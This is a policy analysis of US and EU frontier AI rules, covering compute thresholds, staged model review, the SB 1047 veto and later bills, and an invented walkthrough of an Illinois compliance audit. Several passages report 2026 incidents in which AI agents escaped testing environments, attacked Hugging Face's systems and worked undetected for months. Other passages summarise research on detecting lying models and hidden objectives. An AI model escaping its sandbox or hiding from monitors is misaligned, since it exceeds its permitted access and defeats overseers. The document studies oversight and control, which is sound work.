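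California's current law covers anyone who "intends to use" the threshold amount. This helps with honest companies, and an auditor could check a company's intentions against its budgets and chip orders. It helps less when a company really does change its mind. A lower threshold would make such cases rarer at this scale. At 10^25 operations, the figure in both the EU's AI Act and AB 1, the same run would pass the threshold on its third day, and anyone planning it would know that in advance.

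For the many large models that send each token through only part of the network, the six-times rule should count only the parameters that each token passes through. If each token passed through a tenth of the trillion parameters, the original run would take 9 × 10^24 operations and fall below even the lower threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the answers it is graded on, and the American definitions do not specify whether the computation used to generate them counts.

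### Reviewing a model at several stages

A law could spread the review over several stages, because it is hard to say exactly when training starts and an early reviewer cannot see the model's abilities.

| Stage | What a reviewer can judge | What she cannot know yet | Existing or proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Plan, security, shutdown capability, staffing, forecast | The model's abilities | SB 1047's eight duties, with no audit at this stage |
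| During the run | Test results from saved intermediate versions | What the remaining training will add | The EU code of practice's "trigger points" |
| Before internal use | The finished model's abilities, with and without safeguards | What the model will do with real access to company systems | AB 1's first risk assessment |
| Before release | Filters and access limits | What customers and attackers will try | SB 1047's second set of duties; AB 1 |
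| Every year | Whether the company kept to its plan | What has happened since the audit | Illinois's compliance audit |

Testing during the run is less familiar than the other duties. Training software regularly saves the weights, mainly so that a crash does not ruin the run, and a team can test any saved version. The EU's code lets a company choose its own trigger points for lighter tests, such as a given amount of computing power or time. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power. In the example above, a test at a quarter of the planned total would fall on about day 7 and the next at the end of the run, so the company would train for nearly three weeks between required tests.

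### Theft, internal use and escapes from testing

The first argument for acting before release is that a thief can copy the model's weights during training. No one can recall a stolen copy, so an audit that finds weak security a year later comes too late. This is the best reason to put security first among the duties that apply before training, as SB 1047 did, although how much security is enough still depends on how capable the model is forecast to be.

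A company can also use a finished model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and a duty that begins at release would not cover that period. The danger during those months grows if the model is helping to build its successor. The Carnegie report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others calls on California to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

Harm during development was mostly hypothetical when SB 1047 passed. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) states that some agents worked undetected for months. In the best-known case, according to a lawyer Newsweek interviewed, hundreds of OpenAI agents compromised the infrastructure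 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

These incidents are strong evidence against waiting until release to impose duties, but weaker evidence for imposing them before training, since a developer could have prevented the incidents by securing its test environment after the training run. Still, SB 1047's second set of duties did not apply to a model in "reasonable evaluation", so only the eight duties from before the run would have covered an agent that escaped from a test. Of those eight, the shutdown capability and the catch-all duty to take other appropriate measures look relevant.

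### Delay, uncertainty and compute as a measure of risk

Opponents of early duties can point to the record of forecasting model capabilities. If nobody knows what a model will be able to do, a reviewer before the training run will either approve it with little scrutiny or demand safeguards against dangers it may not have, but a reviewer after the run can test it.

If the law requires an audit before training can start, waiting for it is expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour. Four weeks of waiting would cost $134 million, slightly more than the 26-day run itself. A company could avoid much of this cost by using the chips for something else or having the audit done while it prepared its data. SB 1047 imposed no such wait, because the developer could start as soon as it had met its own duties.

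Computing power is also a crude guide to danger. A small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a huge one that writes marketing copy, and better methods keep reducing the computing power a given ability requires. The expert group Newsom appointed after the veto treated computing power only as an initial filter, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, a news account of the group's 2025 findings. But computing power is useful for duties that begin early, because a company can calculate it before it has a model to test.

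The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require the Under Secretary to review the computing threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in efficiency, but would allow only increases. If a dangerous model could be trained with half as much computing power as before, the threshold ought to fall, but only Congress could lower it.

### The SB 1047 veto and Newsom's change of course

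Newsom's veto message of 29 September 2024 relied heavily on the last of these arguments. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. CalMatters reported that he also argued the bill would curtail innovation. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a

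passage the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later quoted.

Senator Wiener replied that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to imply the bill had no basis in evidence. He argued that the veto left companies with voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

The bill's text addresses part of Newsom's first objection. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, so the definition could have kept up with the technology. But the agency could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold, so a small, dangerous model that cost less than that would have stayed outside the law. Newsom was right about that gap, but it does not necessarily justify exempting the large models too, since a law can cover one source of danger without covering all of them.

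His objection about high-risk settings applies to harms such as those from a biased hiring tool, where the danger comes from how a customer uses the model. It applies poorly to theft of the weights, or to an agent that breaks out of a test, where no customer is involved.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as the result of a year of rethinking after Newsom vetoed an earlier bill. SB 53 dropped that bill's duties tied to the start of a training run. On 18 September, after the incidents of 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how California might require a "kill switch" for frontier models and place independent verifiers in developers' laboratories. Kuang pointed out that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

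The recommendations appeared two months later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They call for independent safety testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", under standards set by the state. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This power goes further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom rejected, which only required developers to be able to shut a model down and left the attorney general to go to court if they would not.

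### Notification in the EU and disclosure under the FRONTIER Act

Two weaker kinds of duty let a government know who is training what, and the EU already has one of them. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its model's training has passed 10^25 operations, or once the company knows that it will. According to the Act's recitals, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power well in advance. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore ask them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

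A company planning the example run would know from its first budget that training would use nine times the EU's compute threshold. It would have to notify the Commission, but it could argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and it could start training without waiting for permission. If it had signed the EU's code of practice, it would also have to finish its safety plan within four weeks of notifying. A signatory that notified early enough would have a plan before day 1 of training, which is closer to SB 1047's order of events than anything in force in the United States.

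The FRONTIER Act would make a filing a condition of development. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary and payment of a fee. The statement would contain:

- the company's identity and every name it does business under;
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in the United States;
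- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did so in the past five years; for a publicly traded one, only owners of 50 percent or more;
- three points of contact.

The company would have to renew the statement every year, or sooner if the information changed materially or a frontier model was transferred. The penalty is $10,000 a day. The statement would have some value because it would give officials a list of developers and emergency contacts, but it would contain nothing about the model or its safety.

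Under the bill, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model. Once it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, it has 90 days to file its statement, publish its plan and retain its first auditor. A rich company new to the field could therefore complete the 32 days of computing in the example before any of these was due.

The bill would subject very large developers to closer scrutiny. Their licensed assessors would work continuously, report at least every six months and cover internal use. An assessor could therefore be at work during a training run, but the developer would not need the assessor's approval for the run.

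### AB 1's resident evaluators and power to halt training

AB 1 would go further than either, mainly because the state would assign the evaluators. The bill would require risk assessments before internal use and before release, but developers would not have to complete them to start a training run. However, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told Newsweek that it would require independent evaluation of models at every step, "from development to deployment".

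Resident evaluators would make it less important to define when training begins. An auditor who visits once a year needs a date and a list of things to check, but an evaluator who works in the building could review the security for the next run while still testing the last model. She could also learn that the company had decided on another round of reinforcement learning as soon as its staff did. How much she could learn would depend on her access rights and expertise.

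The lower computing threshold would matter as much, because it would cover companies that SB 53 does not. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects its sponsors to fix some technical problems.

AB 1 would also let the California Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reported. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary lists containing a critical safety incident as one use for such an order, which suggests that something has already gone wrong. But she told Newsweek that the government could shut models down "if the risks are too high". The difference matters most for training. If officials must wait for an incident, they could not stop a training run because a test partway through showed that the model had alarming skill with viruses.

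If a company stopped a training run, it would lose perhaps a few hours of work, because it could resume from the last saved version of the weights. The larger cost would be idle chips, about $4.8 million a day at the assumed price, unless the company found another use for them.

A companion bill, SB 27, would let the same office limit how much computing power companies use for frontier AI research and development, and delay their use of new models to automate AI research. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and serving customers.

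## How an audit is carried out

Nobody has yet carried out an audit under an American frontier AI law, and the first cannot come before 2028, when the duty in section 10(d) of the Illinois Act begins. That subsection specifies whom a company may hire, what the report must contain and when the company must publish it, but leaves the auditor to decide most of how the audit is done. Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer with the checkable biology clause, hires an auditor in November 2028 to examine its conduct during that year.

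### Engagement and scope

The developer and the auditor start by agreeing on a contract. The Illinois General Assembly required that the auditor be competent and have no financial interest in the developer, and that the fee not depend on the result. The Act does not specify which staff the auditor may interview or how to settle a dispute over a document, so the contract has to cover both. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments of AI companies usually use confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and they recommend standard terms.

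The audit covers all of section 10, which includes the safety plan, the reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of internal-use risk that go to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. Read literally, the Act requires the auditor to check whether Larkmoor's executives told reporters the truth about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour incident reports and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so she does not audit them, though she would see how the company handles incidents because the plan must describe it. The law firm Cooley says the audit covers compliance with the whole Act, but the text limits it to section 10.

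The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing has detailed rules that fit this description, but Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria. The auditor would probably borrow a general method from financial auditing and design the individual tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so that they cannot adjust the tests to fit what they find.

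### What the auditor may see

Larkmoor must give her "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the Act. It may impose security rules on much the same grounds as it may redact its published plan. Examples listed by the Illinois General Assembly include limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials, a requirement to review them on the company's premises, and confidentiality. For example, she might have to read test logs on a company laptop in a locked room and leave her notebook there each evening.

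These rules could hinder the audit. Financial auditors must keep enough working papers for another experienced auditor to follow what they did, and an auditor who may not take notes cannot do that. One solution would be to store the auditor's working papers under seal at Larkmoor's office. The Act does not say who keeps them. Larkmoor must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but section 10(d) does not require anyone to keep the evidence behind it.

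The word "materials" clearly covers documents and logs, but it is unclear whether it also covers the model itself, the computing power to test it, or an hour with the engineer who trained it. The Act also doesn't name anyone to decide what is "reasonably necessary" when the auditor and the company disagree. Brundage and colleagues want quick independent mediation, and they want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditors do in other fields. An Illinois auditor can at least record a refusal, because the audit report must describe the information she reviewed.

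An investigation in 2026 shows how narrow access can be without such a law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside inquiry, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything not already public. In September 2026, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for evaluators who would work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026).

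### How much each kind of access reveals

An auditor with black-box access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and the model's internal activity while it runs. Gray-box access is anything in between.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much each step helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the target model it could see. On two of the three tasks, the score was the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

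The value of deeper access depended heavily on the task. Probes estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people mostly needed more queries and more capacity, and deeper access reduced their average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Deeper access mattered far more for detecting a developer who secretly answered a query with the model's response to some other input. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however many queries they made, while those with full access averaged roughly 0.7.

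The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer, the one closest to the output, improved the probes most, and further access added very little. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access (0.90). A probe with both the layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. But these probes were trained on models told to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the scores of probes with the most data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

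The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures will not apply to a frontier model. The more useful finding is that the access an auditor needs depends on what she is checking. To check whether Larkmoor ran a test on time, she needs only the logs. If she suspects that the company showed her a different model from the one it uses, or that the model is hiding something, black-box access may be nearly useless. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only black-box access did not.

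The case for using interviews in an audit rests on reasoned judgment rather than measurement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts four categories of audit information: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Procedural information includes written procedures and evaluation methods, and an auditor who cannot see enough of it can judge only what a company intends. Operational information includes interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and without it an auditor cannot test whether a safeguard works in practice. Even an auditor with full access to the company should also seek evidence from outside it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that does not emerge in controlled tests.

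### Was every model tested before extensive internal use?

Larkmoor tells its auditor that it tested every model before using it extensively inside the company. Its plan defines extensive use as use by more than 100 employees, and says the evaluation team runs the Laboratory Assistance Test before a model reaches that point.

The safety team gives the auditor nine test reports, one for each of nine models. An untested model would be missing from these reports, so she builds her own list of models from records that the safety team does not control. The internal gateway, the software through which employees reach every model, logs who used which model and when. The log shows 11 model names with more than 100 users in 2028.

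One of the two extra names belongs to a copy of a tested model, with an identical weight file. The other, coding-b, is a model Larkmoor made by giving one of the nine tested models more reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

For each of the ten distinct models, she now compares the date the test finished with the date the 101st employee first used the model.

| Record | What she samples | Result |
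|---|---|---|
| Gateway log | Every model name with more than 100 users in 2028 | 11 names, 10 distinct models |
| Test system's log | The finishing time for all ten models | Nine tests finished in time, one 24 days late |
| Stored answers | 60 answers from each of three tests, which she has a biologist regrade | 178 of 180 grades agree |
| Staff interviews | Five people, including the head of evaluation and the engineer who opened access to coding-b | The engineer thought the earlier test was enough; the head of evaluation had not heard of the model |
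| Gateway settings | An attempt to add a 101st user to an untested dummy model | The gateway lets the user in |

Coding-b was the model tested late. The 101st employee used it on 9 May, but the test didn't finish until 2 June. The auditor takes both dates from automatic logs, because someone could have typed any date on a report afterwards. If Larkmoor deleted gateway logs after 90 days, she could not have checked most of the year. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

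The dummy model in the last row tests the control, meaning whatever is supposed to prevent the mistake. A plan can be correct even if nothing enforces it. At Larkmoor, people remembered to test nine models on time, but nothing would have stopped them from going ahead if they had forgotten.

She sends Larkmoor her draft so that it can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend this step, but the Illinois Act does not mention it. Larkmoor points out that 28 of the 640 accounts that used coding-b before 2 June belonged to automated agents, and she changes the figure to 612 employees. Larkmoor also argues that coding-b was only a new version of a tested model. She rejects this because the extra training had raised the model's score past the plan's 60 percent threshold. The earlier version answered 125 of the 240 questions correctly (52 percent), and coding-b answered 158 (66 percent).

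The Act does not define a "material" deviation. One late test in ten might look minor, but hundreds of people used the model for more than three weeks, it was over the threshold, and no control existed. Her finding reads:

> We found a material deviation from the framework, which requires the Laboratory Assistance Test before more than 100 employees use a model. The 101st employee used coding-b on 9 May 2028, but the test did not finish until 2 June, when 612 employees had used the model. Coding-b scored 66 percent. Staff believed that testing an earlier version, which scored 52 percent, was sufficient. The internal gateway does not check for a test result. We recommend that it block the 101st user until the evaluation team has recorded one.

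### The seven parts of the report

The Illinois General Assembly listed seven things that every report must include:

- (A) whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- (B) any material deviations, with an explanation of each, its rationale, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- (C) a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties;
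- (D) the names of everyone who worked on the audit;
- (E) the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts her staff have;
- (F) the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- (G) the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The coding-b finding goes in part B, and the gateway's missing check also belongs in part C. Part A is harder to decide because Larkmoor tested nine of ten models on time, so the auditor might reasonably conclude that it substantially complied despite one material deviation. Someone who read only part A would then not know about the deviation.

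Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor state how confident she is and list what she left out and why. An Illinois auditor could include both under part F, but a page of generalities could also satisfy it.

### Publication and the unredacted report

She delivers the report on 16 March 2029. Larkmoor then has until 15 April to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. By then, more than eleven months have passed since the deviation. The state would not have learned of it sooner from Larkmoor's regular summaries of internal-use risk, because those summarise assessments, and Larkmoor had no assessment of coding-b for the 24 days in question.

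Larkmoor writes the summary and makes the redactions. It may redact only on the grounds permitted for its plan, which do not include avoiding embarrassment. But nobody reviews the redactions before publication, and the company could argue that public safety justifies withholding the model's biology score. If its summary reported substantial compliance and left out the deviation, the ban on misleading statements might apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that the summary is fair and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration.

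Companies and evaluators are already arguing over who controls what is published from voluntary reviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. A follow-up, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), gives the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

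Under Illinois law, the public would see roughly the same material as it would have seen under SB 1047, but state officials would see less. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the unredacted audit report on request and exempted it from public-records requests. An Illinois official who asks for the report gets it "with redactions". The law firm DLA Piper's note *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

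The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests. Legislators evidently expected the state to hold one sometimes, perhaps because a company volunteered it or a court ordered it. But an attorney general would first need a reason to go to court, and the redactions might hide that reason. California's rule was better because it would have let the attorney general check whether the redactions were justified while still keeping the company's secrets out of public view.

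### When the plan itself is weak

While building her list, the auditor finds another model that the safety team never tested. For seven months, 40 researchers used it to direct 5,000 automated agents that wrote and ran experiments on Larkmoor's servers. The auditor reports no deviation because the plan requires a test only when more than 100 employees use a model.

Larkmoor's threshold is based on the number of people, which made sense when each employee held one conversation with a model. It does not cover the use that most resembles the escapes of 2026. The company complied fully with its plan, and a reader of the audit report could easily conclude that its internal use was under control.

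The auditor has few ways to raise the problem that Larkmoor's control ignores 5,000 agents. Her recommendations under part B are for improving compliance, and Larkmoor already complies. Part C gives her more room because, as DLA Piper notes, the Act doesn't define "internal controls". She could write that a control that ignores 5,000 agents is inadequate, but if she were cautious or hoped to be hired again, she could assess only whether the existing control worked.

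Financial auditors call a version of this problem the expectations gap. The public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has promised much less. Assessing whether the plan is adequate would narrow the gap, but the assessor would need standards to judge the plan against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing rules contain few substantive standards and mostly require companies to have a policy.

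### Auditing the whole company

The proposal is broader than the Illinois audit in two ways. Auditors would judge a company's practices against industry best practice and regulation as well as the company's own plan. They would also cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Social harms are outside the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk.

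Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to look at the company as a whole because an accurate assessment of one model can mislead her about the company. The model the developer shows her may be the best behaved of many, and its settings may change after she tests it. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools. The company may also protect its stored weights less well than its public product. The auditor should therefore examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and how the company makes decisions. The Larkmoor auditor found coding-b only because she looked at the whole company.

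The proposal then grades audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
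| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
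| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. AAL-1 audits were possible in January 2026, and the proposal counts a review of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR among the first. The proposal expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of 2026. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though heavy investment might change that during 2027.

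An Illinois audit does not correspond exactly to one level on this scale. The Larkmoor auditor's work on logs, decisions and interviews resembles AAL-2. But if Larkmoor had persuaded her that the model was not among the "materials" she needed, she would have had less access to it than an AAL-1 auditor gets. Two companies could both publish clean Illinois reports after audits of very different depth, and readers would have to work out the difference from part F. A law could avoid this by setting a minimum level, but the levels are still preliminary, and nobody has tested whether two auditors working at the same level would reach the same conclusion.

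The proposal also differs in timing. It calls for annual or twice-yearly reviews only of things that change slowly, such as governance. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor changes to settings. This system would probably have caught coding-b in May.

### Cost and delay

The published cost figures are rough estimates, which Brundage and colleagues offer "with very high uncertainty". Several of these researchers work for groups that evaluate AI models, so they know the prices but also have an interest in the market. The sums are still small for the companies concerned. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the Illinois duty covers. At $2 per chip per hour, the same money would pay for running 100,000 chips for five hours.

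Besides paying the auditor's fee, a company has to set up secure rooms and accounts, and its engineers have to answer questions and find records. Rivals that are not audited avoid this burden. Brundage and colleagues regard this as a reason for wide participation, and a legal duty on every large developer would remove the disparity among them. They concede that a mandate could also burden companies without a matching gain in safety. That seems most likely where the audit checks compliance with a vague plan, because the company bears the full burden of an audit and the public learns little.

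The Illinois audit does not hold up any training run or release, so delay is a weaker objection to it. Delay would be a serious objection to a law that required an AAL-2 audit before every release, because such an audit takes months. A company that releases a major model every two months would always be waiting for one. Auditors would avoid most of that wait if they reviewed the company's general practices once a year and only the new tests and safeguards before each release.

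Companies seem to worry more about leaked secrets than about audit fees. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators on their premises might carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since an auditor with several clients would know things each of them would pay to learn about the others. Proposed remedies included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Protecting secrets is difficult because, according to another of Reuters' sources, the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

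Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break in. In mergers, a "clean team" reads the confidential files and stays out of any decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the developer, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also propose that company staff watch evaluators, but this would conflict with their recommendation that a company not be able to observe the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them.

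Another drawback, Cooley warns, is that an audit report may show regulators where to investigate and become evidence in lawsuits. The public has little reason to regret this if the report describes a real breach, but it gives companies a motive to keep awkward discussions out of writing, or to route them through lawyers so that legal privilege protects them. Cooley advises developers to review the role of privilege before their first audit. The Illinois Act does not specify whether auditors can demand privileged documents that they reasonably need.

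## Who would certify the auditors

Larkmoor's auditor had to read server logs, find a biologist to regrade test answers and recognise that the tests no longer covered the model because it had since been trained further. An auditor without those skills could have read the nine test reports, found them in order and signed. Lawmakers and standards bodies have come up with five ways to keep unqualified auditors out, which differ mainly in who judges an auditor's competence and when.

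| Arrangement | Who judges the auditor | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | The developer that hires her | Before each audit | SB 315 (Illinois), from 2028 |
| Government licence | A federal official | Before her first assessment, and again if something goes wrong | FRONTIER Act, in committee |
| State approval | A state agency | Before she may call herself an approved body | SB 813 (California), criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
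| Accreditation or oversight board | A standards body, or inspectors who review finished audits | Before she starts, then periodically | ISO/IEC 42006; the US board for company auditors |
| Government testers | The government that employs her | When it hires her | CAISI; the UK AI Security Institute |

### Illinois: no certifier

The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" but did not specify who would judge that competence. In practice, the developer judges it when hiring the auditor.

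The Act gives one example of competence: a firm can point to its record of hiring people, as staff or contractors, who are technical experts on frontier model safety. Read literally, this example covers a firm that once hired such a person for a week, even if she left long before the audit. The audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, so a reader might notice if no expert took part.

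If Larkmoor hired an incompetent firm, the attorney general could argue that the company had failed to retain a qualified auditor, but he would have to do so after the fact and probably from a redacted report. Section 10 gives him no power to bar the firm from auditing another developer the following year.

An advantage of this arrangement is that audits can start in January 2028 without waiting for a new office to open and process applications. A new firm with good staff can also compete at once, and Illinois avoids setting qualifications for a job that nobody has done yet.

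### Are there enough auditors?

At a committee hearing on 20 May 2026, Ninia Linero of TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit duty. She said it would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without "established national standards, certifications, or clear regulatory guardrails", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said that a working group of lawmakers had checked whether anyone could do the audits and had found a developing group of "small boutique firms", as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary capabilities. The House passed the bill 110 to 0.

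TechNet and three other trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had made the same objection more bluntly in a letter opposing California's AB 1405. They called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage in July 2026.

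Linero and Didech could both be right, because Linero was talking about standards and certificates while Didech was talking about firms. A competent firm can compare the date of a test with the date of a release without a certificate, but it has no standard to consult on how good a biology filter has to be.

The number of organizations that do this work depends on whether it means auditing developers or testing models. METR's review of Anthropic was among the first audits of a developer. More groups test models, including at least four private ones. OpenAI's 2025 report on GPT-5 alone describes outside tests by METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The large accounting firms employ many thousands of people who know how to check records, but probably few who could tell a good biology test from a bad one.

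Demand for audits under the Illinois Act will be small. Perhaps a dozen companies in the world both train models above 10^26 operations and take in more than $500 million a year, so there would be about a dozen audits. Didech is probably right that enough firms exist to do compliance audits on that scale, especially if accountants and specialists work together. Qualified people will be scarcer for adequacy assessments, because many of those who could judge a developer's safeguards work for a developer or recently did. Other governments may soon compete for them too. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

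The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took the trade groups' letter as a clue to why every earlier attempt to mandate AI audits in the state had failed. In its view, the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards, and with what guarantees of independence, rather than a lack of interest. Companies resist a mandate because the auditing profession barely exists, but few people will train as auditors unless the law requires audits.

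Illinois legislators dealt with this by setting a date for mandatory audits, then postponing it from 2027 to 2028. California's legislators decided to organise the auditors before imposing any mandate. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

### The FRONTIER Act: a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require anyone who performs adequacy assessments of very large developers to be licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as an independent verification organization (IVO). Yearly compliance auditors would not need a licence; the bill borrows Illinois's "demonstrated competence" wording for them. A developer too small for the adequacy assessment might therefore never deal with a licensed body.

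The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would then submit a plan covering:

- the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use to judge a developer's safety plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it;
- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change;
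- any subcontractors;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and of those subcontractors.

It would also have to report where its money comes from and check its own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must make at least two findings, including that the applicant has demonstrated its independence "from the artificial intelligence industry". Illinois requires only that auditor and developer have no financial interest in each other. A group that reviews five developers for a fee may be independent of each of them and still depend on the industry for all its income. A strict Under Secretary could refuse a licence to some of the most experienced evaluators on this ground.

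The other finding is that every element of the applicant's plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No assessor can ensure that, because only the developer can make the changes. Larkmoor's assessor, for example, could recommend a better biology filter but could not install it. The Under Secretary would presumably accept a plan adequate for detecting a bad filter and recommending a replacement.

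The rules must also provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could tell the Under Secretary whether an applicant's biology tests measure anything useful, which a small office of generalists might struggle to judge. The bill leaves the panels' membership to the rules and does not require the Under Secretary to follow the panels' advice.

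#### Losing the licence

The bill lists six findings that would *require* the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

1. the assessor's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate;
2. the assessor departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work;
3. a material change compromises its independence from the industry;
4. a model it verified fails to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation;
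5. technology has made its methods obsolete;
6. it has failed to meet its obligations under the section of the bill on assessments.

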